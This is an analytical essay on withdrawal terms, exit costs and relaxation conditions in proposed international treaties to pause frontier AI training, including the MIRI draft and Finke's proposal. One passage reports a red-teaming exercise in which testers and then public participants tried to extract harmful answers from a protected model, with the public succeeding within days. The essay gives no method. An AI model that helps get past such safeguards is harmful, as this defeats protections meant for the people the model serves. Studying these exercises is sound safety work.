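Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal provisions they readily found in earlier treaties. After North Korea left the NPT, governments proposed that a departing state should return nuclear equipment it had bought from others. Article XV would also cover chips and factories that the state had built for itself, and the state would have to give them up before it was free of the treaty.

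The requirement is meant to lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that kept its chips might be able to attempt superintelligence quickly, and they think a world without AI chips or the industry that makes them might need a decade or more to rebuild. A state leaving the NPT keeps what it has built, but a state that left this treaty and complied with Article XV would keep almost nothing above the 16-chip level. It might even be able to do less with current AI than members can, because the certificate covers deploying systems above the agreement's thresholds. Read literally, this would bar a departing state from running DeepSeek-R1, which members could still run.

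The article doesn't cover what happens if a state still has its chips when the year ends. Twelve months' notice is the only stated condition for leaving, so withdrawal doesn't depend on the certificate. A state could break the agreement by stalling for a year, then leave with its hardware. Negotiators could make withdrawal take effect only on certification, but the remaining members could then keep a state in indefinitely by refusing to certify it.

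The council's consensus rule creates another problem if the departing state is the United States or China, because nothing suspends that state's seat during the notice period. It could veto every proposed custodian for its chips and block a finding that it was violating the agreement. The Iran deal's snapback was designed to avoid this kind of veto.

### Protective Actions against a state that has left

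Article XII puts pressure on states to comply. It allows any member to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence or intends to do so imminently. These actions include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chip clusters and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they should follow milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government.

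Under Article XV, a country remains subject to these actions after it withdraws. Under a definition earlier in the draft, any AI development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". So if a former member trained one model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the coalition could treat that as grounds for an attack. Withdrawal would end a country's duty to admit inspectors, but in practice the training limits would still apply.

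MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal" and lists it among the alternatives to military conflict. Under the article, departing states acknowledge that cooperation helps everyone avoid Article XII. It reads more like terms on which a country can withdraw without being attacked than like an ordinary withdrawal clause, though the coalition does not promise to leave a country alone even after it disarms.

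Nobody would have to approve an attack beforehand. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Members agree not to retaliate for a justified action, but a former member would still have its rights under the UN Charter, which bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence. However, the Charter's wording is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would reject the idea that a training run comes close to one.

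### The website's version

The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hosts a version of the same draft, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The duty to surrender hardware is nearly identical, but the two versions differ in who would supervise a withdrawal and who could change the rules.

| | Website | MIRI report |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
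| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Notice of withdrawal goes to | A new International Superintelligence Agency | The Coalition Technical Body |
| Who approves control of surrendered chips | The agency | The Executive Council |
| Amendments | Every party must accept them | The council's members must agree |

A departing superpower would have only one of fifteen votes on the website's council, so it could not block its own disarmament. That would also make it less likely to join. Ten members make a quorum, and if the council fails to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting can change the training limit. As few as six countries could therefore raise or lower the limit for everyone, even if the United States and China objected. The report's version protects those two countries, which any agreement most needs, but it also lets either of them block action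 against itself.

### Loosening the limits from within

A member that thinks the limits have become too strict can try to change them instead of leaving. In the report's version, the technical body can adjust the training thresholds unless the United States or China vetoes the change. It can also authorise particular training runs above the ceiling, such as those for medical technology or safety evaluations. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

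These powers can be used to tighten or loosen the limits, and the drafters probably expect to tighten them more often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If the research restrictions failed to slow that trend, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match the capability that had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵.

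Larger changes fall under Article XIV. The council must send a proposed amendment and its reasons to all members, but only the council's members need to agree for it to take effect. Other members can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. But under *Article XIV* on the website, a single objection from any party would defeat an amendment. If the United States and China amended the agreement under the report's version in a way that Japan or France opposed, those countries would have to accept the change or withdraw and give up their chips.

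#### Whether this amounts to an exit plan

Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success going back years.
- Experts broadly agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
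- Strong controls prevent misuse and proliferation.
- A globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Finke treats these four points as conditions for relaxing the limits, but they appear in the report's discussion, not in the draft articles, and Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate. The council could therefore lift the limits when none of the conditions had been met, or keep the limits when all four had.

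People who would rather continue AI development slowly, under tight controls, have criticised the draft online for lacking an exit plan. They also fear that its research restrictions would delay the safety work that could justify ending the halt, since researchers learn much from studying more capable models. Defenders answer that the governing body can judge the evidence when developers produce it, and that people will by then know far better than today's drafters what would count as proof of safety.

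The defenders have a point that nobody could write good criteria now. But the draft has no rule for handling disagreement, so the parties have almost no way to end the pause unless they agree. Suppose the United States became convinced that a new method was safe and China did not. China could veto any loosening, and the United States could leave only by giving up its chips. This would put a country that wanted to keep the halt in a very strong position, whether its doubts were sincere or it simply feared falling behind.

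### The gentler exit in the 2023 draft

A shorter draft from two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has a more conventional withdrawal clause. The treaty also sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations. A state may leave six months after notifying the UN Secretary-General of the extraordinary events behind its decision, and it keeps all its hardware.

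Suppose a training run well above the cap takes three months. Under Miotti's draft, the other parties would have nine months between the notice of withdrawal and the finished model. Under the MIRI draft, they would have fifteen months if the departing state observed the notice period but refused to surrender its chips, and probably years if it surrendered them. The longer notice period by itself adds six months, so most of the intended protection depends on the surrender of the chips.

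Miotti is clearer about how the cap could end. The treaty text allows an international agency to lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. But the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, so it would not exist when the treaty took effect. The cap could come into force 60 days after any two states had ratified the treaty, before anyone could judge that evidence.

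### The case against the surrender clause

A right to withdraw is of little use if a state must disarm first, especially when the state would most want to leave. The most likely "extraordinary event" is that a rival has cheated or that an outsider is close to superintelligence. The withdrawing state would then have to spend a year dismantling its own AI industry while the rival or outsider kept building.

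The earlier example with developers A and B illustrates how having to give up hardware can make a developer less willing to sign. In a version where the pause is extended to 36 months, A takes twelve months to leave if B cheats from the start. If A keeps its chips, it can race for the remaining two years, and it should sign if it thinks B is more than 14% likely to be honest. If A has to surrender them, it gets nothing even after it leaves, and the threshold rises to 33%.

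These figures assume that a race is worth 1 a month to each developer. Scher and colleagues believe that a race to superintelligence would probably end in human extinction, in which case the freedom to rejoin it is worth very little. If a race is worth only 0.1 a month, the threshold with surrender falls to about 3%. How unreasonable a government finds the clause therefore depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

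This defence is more convincing when a state signs than when it leaves. A government that still feared superintelligence would have little reason to withdraw in order to race. The clause would mostly apply to governments that had stopped believing in the danger, perhaps after an election, and which would see giving up their chips as a pure loss.

#### Whether a great power would sign

Critics also doubt that a superpower would give a body irrevocable authority over its most important technology. A failed 1946 proposal partly supports this doubt. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto over punishing violators, and the Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and that the United States would lose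 its technological lead under their plan.

Even a government that signed might not comply. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Under the MIRI draft, a state that changed its mind would have to either withdraw openly and give up its hardware or cheat secretly, and some would cheat.

MIRI's researchers don't insist on the details. One of them, replying to critics online, expected hard bargaining over the withdrawal terms and expressed little confidence in the ones the team had chosen. The website's writers likewise describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". Their main reply is that being outside the treaty would be worse for a state than membership. If leaders feared superintelligence enough to create such a coalition, a country that refused to join, or left, would be unable to buy AI chips and might face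 attacks on its AI projects.

The draft denies non-members access to AI chips and to the equipment for making them. MIRI argues in a follow-up post that this is feasible because so few companies control the supply chain. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Chips also break and become obsolete, so a non-member's existing stock would lose value over time. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work.

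The website's version would apply some of this pressure before a state gave notice. Before approving a sale of chipmaking equipment, the International Superintelligence Agency would have to weigh the risk that the buyer might withdraw from the treaty. Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT with little consequence, but a member of this treaty might lose access to new machinery just by making such a threat.

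The argument is convincing for a middle-sized country that imports its chips, but much weaker for the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. MIRI's post assumes a coalition of both countries and their close allies, and that assumption fails if either superpower leaves. If the United States withdrew, the coalition would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to side with China and stop supplying their main ally. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips and makes its own, so if it withdrew, the return of those restrictions would be a familiar hardship.

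#### If the departing state refuses to cooperate

A state leaving in order to build superintelligence would have every reason to keep its chips, and MIRI's post recognises that departing members pose an outsized risk because the coalition would hold most of the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues note that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT. They offer three devices that would depend less on a departing state's goodwill:

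- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips, so that the chips stopped working unless several countries kept renewing their approval.
- Members could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

They left all three out and kept to what they call "minimal deterrence methods". The switches and locks would enforce the treaty most directly, but they would let each superpower cripple the other's AI industry at any time, including the permitted services that businesses and hospitals use every day. Each would worry that the other might use them first in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Confiscation by a third country would be slower and easier to reverse, but the host would have to be willing to defy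 a superpower. Without any of these measures, a coalition facing an American or Chinese refusal would have to choose between sanctions that might not work and an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

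## Finke's proposal for a five-year limit with four months' notice

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke proposes much easier exit terms than MIRI does. A limit on training compute would last five years, and a party could leave on four months' notice without giving up its chips. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign and cap training much as Scher and colleagues propose, and that some weaker states stay out. No party can switch off another's hardware.

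NATO has 32 members, so the agreement would have 33 parties. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, with its chip factories, would be outside it unless they joined separately. An outsider might therefore have good access to hardware even if it is weak in AI research.

### Seven ways to decide when a limit should end

Finke judges conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria. The first is accuracy, meaning that the limit should rise when development has become safe and not before. The second is verifiability, or whether the parties can check that the condition holds. The third is how much sovereignty the condition leaves each state, and the fourth is whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

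| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Points, equal weights (of 8) | Points, ranked weights (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 4 | 13 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 4 | 12 |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 4 | 11 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 5 | 10 |
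| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 3 | 10 |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 3 | 5 |
| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium | – | – |

The order of the criteria matters a good deal, as the last two columns show. They give two points for a high grade and one for a medium grade. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit wins with five points out of eight, even though a date reveals nothing about whether AI is safe. If accuracy counts four times as much as precedent, verifiability three times and sovereignty twice, progress in preparedness wins and the time limit falls to joint fourth. (The points and weights are invented, while the grades are Finke's.)

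Nobody has written a good test for preparedness. Finke sketches a few possibilities, such as mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour, a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, or resistance to attack. In one experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on every question. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised its limit too early. Finke also suggests that each state could submit a plan for dealing with job losses and other disruption. Finke recommends none of these conditions in particular and considers none sufficient alone.

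An absence of incidents is easier to check. But one database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors, so a condition of no incidents would probably never be met. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke mainly objects that safe use of today's models is weak evidence about the more powerful ones that developers would build once the limit rose.

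A global project would let countries develop AI together instead of racing. The parties could easily see whether it existed, but it might become more powerful than any of its members. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

### Accept the limit first, agree on the conditions later

Finke's recommendation combines a time limit, a later specification and a withdrawal clause:

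1. The limit takes effect, and the parties set up a new organisation.
2. The organisation drafts relaxation conditions, which must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. If the parties accept the conditions, the organisation judges when developers and states have met them.
4. If the parties can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
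5. Throughout, a party may withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members promised mainly to do research and left binding cuts to a later agreement, which they reached in Montreal in 1987. Finke would impose the restrictions immediately and postpone only the conditions for lifting them, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did. The delay would also let the drafters of those conditions learn how the limit affects safety research, which they would need to know.

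Letting the parties decide protects them from an organisation that turns out too lax or too strict. But it also gives a great deal of power to any party that wants to resume training, because that party can reject every draft, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. The vetoes in the MIRI draft, by contrast, favour whichever superpower wants the halt to continue.

Unanimity among 33 parties would also be hard to get. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it is only 18%. Allies would coordinate, so the real odds should be better. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead name a smaller group whose agreement is enough. If that group were just the United States and China, the chance would be 90% on the same assumption, though the other 31 parties might object.

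Some plans lack even a weak procedure of this kind. In Plan A, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China watch each other's AI research and can destroy each other's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it includes no method for the two countries to settle what to prohibit, other than bargaining and threats. One of the scenario's authors replied that handling disputes case by case would still improve on the present, and invited better ideas. Finke's organisation would at least give the governments a draft to argue over, but they would still have to bargain, probably mostly in the fifth year.

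Finke hopes that experts will agree more as the risks become clearer, and proposes surveying American and Chinese researchers now to find out where they already agree. If they agreed on what counts as adequate preparation, the treaty could state the conditions from the start and would not need the new organisation.

### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the notice period on how long developers take to build data centres. Four months is near the fast end of that range. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first part of its Colossus 1 site in Memphis in 122 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the site's capacity that September was equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

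If an outsider starts to build a site of that size and a party gives notice the same day, the party will be free to exceed the limit at about the time the outsider can switch on its chips. With a longer notice period, the outsider could train while the party was still bound by the limit.

The margin is thin, though. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete a run at the limit in less than six hours. If the party noticed the construction a month late, the outsider could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 130 times the limit, before the party was free of the limit. Such a delay is plausible, because an outsider could put its chips in a disused factory, as xAI did. The party would at least have its own data centres ready, because the agreement caps only training.

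Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the frontier. States have used such clauses in ways that others disputed, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States with the ABM Treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty, which no state could leave before the end of 1936, was relatively successful.

The argument does not account for cheating by a member. Finke's recommendation has no separate breach clause, so a party that caught another training above the limit would presumably cite extraordinary events and withdraw. Without a withdrawal clause, that party would have to rely on the slow default rules on material breach. Dropping the withdrawal clause would be safer if Finke added a snapback for proven violations.

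#### Errors in the treaty record

Finke supports the recommendation with a survey of earlier treaties, and some of its details are wrong.

| Subject | Finke's account | What happened or what the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Six months | Three months |
| Japan's notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty | At the end of a 24-year period | December 1934, less than 13 years after signing |
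| When a party could first give that notice | After about 14 years | By the end of 1934, to end the treaty in December 1936 |
| New START's extension | One month before expiry | Two days before expiry |

The first error makes Finke's four months' notice look two months shorter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, when it is a month longer. The errors about the naval treaty matter less, because that treaty did bind its parties for a fixed term with no way to withdraw. But one party's notice could end it after that term, so it is a poor model for a permanent ban on leaving.

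### The jump when the limit expires

A cap on training doesn't stop anyone from buying chips. Companies would still want chips to run existing models for customers, and they could use the same chips for training on the day the limit expired.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute available for one training run grew at that rate under a fixed limit, the compute used in a run could jump by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98, when the limit expired after five years. A two-year extension would give the parties more time to agree on safe conditions, but if they still failed, the possible jump would grow to a factor of 2.5⁷, or about 610.

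The result depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Basis | After five years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Invented, for a slower build-up | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 2.5-fold | New chips sold each quarter | 98-fold | 610-fold |
| 3.3-fold | Largest single data centre | 380-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 5-fold | Frontier training runs since 2020 | 3,125-fold | 78,125-fold |

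Growth might well slow, since a limit on training would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips. It had already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. But a training run usually needs many chips in one place, and the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is the 3.3-fold annual rate. The last row shows Epoch AI's estimate of the trend for frontier language models, which a limit would interrupt. A 98-fold jump after five years is modest compared with that trend, but it would come all at once, and developers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

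The calculation also assumes that the limit starts at the size of the largest run developers can manage. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would be far lower, since xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as many, to train its 2025 model Grok 4. After 98-fold growth from that level, developers could manage runs about 49,000 times the limit. The first 500-fold increase would only return them to what they had done in 2025, so the parties should worry about the 98-fold growth beyond that.

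Better algorithms would improve models throughout the five years, even under the limit, so most of their effect would come before the last day. Developers might still have methods ready that work only in runs larger than the limit allows.

#### Why the build-up could shorten the pause

A growing stock of chips also makes cheating faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a follower that resumes after a year of pause needs 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though the gap in capability is unchanged.

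By about month 33, catching up in Gan's model takes less than four months. A leader bound by Finke's notice period would then lose its lead before it could leave the agreement, even if it detected the breach on the first day. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the model's equation gives a date of around month 51, still within the five years. These dates come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, but they suggest that a fixed notice period suits the beginning of a pause better than its end. Negotiators could shorten it in stages.

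The danger after a breakdown might be greater too. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute would make it about five times as fast. By that rule, a 98-fold build-up of compute would compress a year of such progress into about two weeks. Forethought points out that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway has little to lose from the extra speed, while someone who expects a slow and fairly safe transition has much more to lose.

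#### Raising the limit in steps

One remedy is to loosen the limit before it expires. Suppose it stays fixed for three years and then rises tenfold in each of the last two. By the end of year five, the limit is 100 times its original level and hardware has grown 98-fold, so expiry brings no jump. The limit could instead rise a little over threefold every six months during those two years, so that developers could test one generation of models before training the next.

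Loosening the limit in steps would shorten the strict part of the pause from five years to three, and the parties would be promising to loosen it before they knew whether that was safe. They could make each step depend on the new organisation's conditions, but if developers failed to meet them, the limit would stay low and still jump all at once when the agreement expired. Steps therefore work better in an agreement that continues until the parties have met the conditions than in one with a fixed end date.

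Negotiators could instead restrict chips as well as training. Forethought leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, partly because adding chips later is much easier than persuading governments to destroy data centres they have paid for. A serious argument against this is that developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, which may be safer than getting the same ability from smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow. Software advances also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

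### A treaty that starts the pause when the danger appears

Finke sets when the limit starts but leaves the conditions for ending it to be decided later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that leaves the start open too. The treaty depends on evidence of danger, whereas a reciprocal pause depends on rivals' restraint. The treaty would work only if the United States and China joined.

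Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold. Developers training above it would have to let the institutes, or other public bodies, examine their models periodically during development. If the institutes found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state responsible would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

This design avoids pausing too early, which should make an agreement easier to sign. It also depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Each institute may be able to examine in depth only the models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's findings. The recommended provisions don't cover a case where the American institute wants to stop a Chinese model that the Chinese authorities have cleared.

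They also don't include a duration, a withdrawal clause or a procedure for restarting. The closest thing to a relaxation condition is the requirement that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable. A developer could presumably resume once it had convinced them, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level.

Barten's organisation published an earlier version of the proposal in Time in 2024. It would have let developers continue with general-purpose AI if they showed that the risk of losing control was below "say, 0.002% per year", or one chance in 50,000. The article took this figure from nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper mentions a different nuclear standard, a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. That limit is five times as high. Engineers can estimate such risks for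 a reactor from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, so a developer that had to prove it met either limit today would probably stay paused.

The two versions also pause different things. In the article, countries would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. The paper's provisions would stop only the model that failed, so its developer might fix it while other developers carried on. Some dangers would not lead to a pause under either version. The Existential Risk Observatory, Barten's organisation, says that mass unemployment and extreme inequality have so far been outside its scope, whereas Finke wants relaxation conditions to cover catastrophic effects on society.

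The lack of exit terms could matter more here than in Finke's proposal. By the time the institutes called for a pause, developers would already be close to the capability the institutes feared and would still have all the chips they had bought, so a cheat might need only weeks to reach it. A state that wanted to leave in response would have only the default rules of treaty law, which require twelve months' notice.

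## How easy leaving should be: theory and a worked example

Finke would let a party leave a pause on four months' notice and keep its chips. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give twelve months' notice and would lose its chips. Existing treaties differ just as much. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but one that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must go on protecting existing foreign investments for another twenty years. Economists and legal scholars have tried to explain such differences, mainly by studying trade and environmental agreements.

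### Insurance before signing, temptation afterward

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. No government knows how a treaty will turn out, so an easy exit makes more governments willing to sign and may make them willing to promise more. Once the treaty is in force, however, the same clause lets members leave whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and a member that would rather cooperate has less reason to invest in an arrangement its partners may abandon. If leaving is heavily restricted, some governments won't sign, and others will break the treaty when it becomes unexpectedly harder to comply with.

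*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about deeper commitments. In its model, the depth of cooperation affects how likely a nation is to leave, and the possibility of exit makes a shallower agreement the best choice at the outset. For a pause, that would mean a higher compute limit than the parties would choose if they could commit permanently.

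A member can also leave, or threaten to leave, to get its way. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and UNESCO in 1984, taking its funding with it, and later rejoined both. Helfer treats these departures as attempts to change the organisations from outside. In a pause between two superpowers, either could demand concessions by hinting that it might withdraw, and the hint would be more believable the easier it was to leave.

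States occasionally withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period had any withdrawals. Some withdrawals were routine, such as leaving an obsolete convention on joining its replacement. But the count omits threats to leave, so it understates how much governments use exit as leverage.

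### Putting a price on escape

Rosendorff and Milner ask what an exit should cost in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over tariffs, and in each period an unexpected event changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. A government can keep its tariffs low, break the agreement, or use an escape clause, which lets it raise tariffs for one period at a cost *k*. Its choice depends on *g*, what it would gain by raising tariffs in that period.

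- If *g* is less than *k*, it keeps to the agreement.
- If *g* is more than *k*, and *k* is below a ceiling *K*, it pays and goes back to low tariffs in the next period.
- If *g* is more than *k*, but *k* is above the ceiling, it breaks the agreement for good.

At the ceiling, *K*, a government is indifferent between accepting the penalty for using the escape clause to stay in the agreement and giving up all future cooperation. If the penalty is very small, the agreement survives but achieves little, because members use the clause constantly. If the penalty exceeds *K*, governments won't use the clause, and the agreement will collapse when a large enough shock eventually arrives.

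Trade practice roughly fits the model. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Countries used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they imposed antidumping duties, which carried no such obligation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. When negotiators created the World Trade Organization, they tried to make the escape clause more attractive by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use.

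Attaching a burden to leaving also helps when partners can't check an excuse. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study escape clauses where each government alone knows how much political pressure it faces. A government under mild pressure can claim the pressure is severe, but it is less likely to do so if the claim carries a burden.

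The ABM and INF treaties had no escape clause of this kind. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that domestic pressure is weaker and more predictable in arms control than in trade. By that reasoning, an AI pause would need an escape clause, because it would restrict companies with enormous investments and many lobbyists. A more serious obstacle is that researchers would keep what they had learned from a year of training, whereas a government can reverse a tariff after a year. An escape clause in a pause should therefore cover things a party can give back, such as extra chips for running existing models, but not training runs above the cap.

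A fixed term is another way to limit the damage from a bad bargain. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that a set duration with planned renegotiation makes the first agreement easier to reach, since no party has to accept its share of the gains permanently. Rosendorff and Milner answer that renegotiating a whole agreement takes more effort and is more likely to fail than using an escape clause within one. New START, which expired before talks on a successor had begun, supports their view.

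### What the data show about notice periods

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined 86 international agreements. It found longer notice periods where members had more to gain by cheating, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). Finke's four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile of those agreements, which looks short for a pause that any developer could profit from breaking.

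Some treaties also have a waiting period, during which nobody may give notice. Members of the Paris climate agreement had to wait three years and then give a year's notice. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports that Koremenos found longer waiting periods in treaties with "commitment problems", where a government may later be tempted to abandon a policy it now wants to follow. A pause would have this problem at every change of government.

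Peacock and her co-authors tested whether notice periods affect membership by recording the notice periods of 619 environmental agreements and modelling which states signed which agreements between 2004 and 2014. The last column of the table converts the coefficients of their main model into odds.

| Notice period | Share of agreements | Odds that a state signs, compared with 12 months |
|---|---|---|
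| Less than 12 months | Just over 25% | About one-sixth |
| Exactly 12 months | 34% | 1 |
| More than 12 months | 2% | More than 10 times |
| None stated | 36% | Just over half |

On these figures, easier exit attracted fewer members, which contradicts the insurance argument. But the evidence is fragile, because two per cent of 619 is about a dozen agreements, and the effect of long notice was reversed in data for 1994 to 2004. States also preferred notice periods they had accepted before, so familiarity explains part of the pattern. Peacock and colleagues did not measure compliance, so their results can't show whether members with a long notice period kept their promises better.

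Signatures also help little if members then leave. The economist Scott Barrett reasons that no court or police force can hold sovereign states to a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if no member would do better outside it and no outsider would do better inside. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that a treaty with many members can meet these conditions only when cooperation adds little to what countries would have done anyway. When it adds a lot, countries gain too much by staying out while others bear the cost.

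A pause between the United States and China partly avoids this problem, because neither could leave and expect the other to keep pausing. The other's return to training would itself be an exit cost. But in a pause with 33 parties, a small country could withdraw, offer its territory for data centres and reasonably expect the rest to continue. The treaty would have to create an exit cost for that country, for instance by cutting off chip exports to it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) notes that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to have low exit costs, so negotiators would be working against the usual pattern.

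### How much leaving should cost

A small model shows when a single exit cost can work. Suppose a pause is worth *b* to a party if it goes well. With probability *p* it goes badly, and the party leaves at a cost *k*. Staying out from the start is worth nothing. The party expects (1 − *p*)*b* − *pk* from joining, so it joins only if

*k* ≤ (1 − *p*)*b* / *p*.

After joining, it sometimes faces a temporary temptation worth *t*, such as the chance to be the first to try a new training method at full scale. It resists only if *k* is greater than *t*.

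This example uses invented values of *b* = 10, *p* = 0.4 and *t* = 6. The party joins if leaving costs no more than 15 and resists the temptation to leave if leaving costs more than 6, so any cost above 6 and up to 15 meets both conditions. If *p* rises to 0.7, the party joins only if leaving costs no more than 4.3, which is too little to make it resist. With these values of *b* and *t*, no cost meets both conditions once *p*, the chance that the pause goes badly, reaches 62.5%.

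Negotiators can restore it by making the cost of leaving depend on the reason. Suppose the 70% consists of a 50% chance of a verified trigger, meaning that inspectors prove a rival's breach or an outsider passes the cap, and a 20% chance of some other disappointment. If leaving after a verified trigger has no cost, the party has only a 20% chance of bearing the cost *k*. It joins if 0.2*k* is no more than 3, so the cost of leaving for other reasons can again be anywhere between 6 and 15. Leaving after a trigger could also have a cost, as long as it was less than 3.6.

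This works only if inspectors can reliably prove that a real trigger has occurred. If they could prove only 40% of real triggers, the party would face the full penalty half the time. The highest penalty it would accept would then be 6, and the range would again be empty. The lower penalty must also be hard to claim on a pretext. A self-judging clause like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would let any party claim it, because each party decides for itself whether its reason for leaving qualifies.

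The model so far leaves out the option of staying in and cheating. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats and the penalty is 16, so the expected penalty is 8. If a party would lose more than 8 by leaving openly, it will do better to cheat when it no longer wants to pause. The loss from leaving must then be between 6 and 8, a much narrower range than before. A clause as harsh as the MIRI draft's surrender of chips would need very good inspectors and severe penalties to deter cheating.

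Reputation might give states a further reason to leave lawfully rather than cheat. Helfer expects a state that withdraws lawfully and explains why to usually lose less standing than one that breaks the agreement. Finke assumes that loss of reputation would be the main penalty for violating an AI agreement if no party could shut down another's chips. But reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and a government that thought advanced AI would make it self-sufficient might not care about it.

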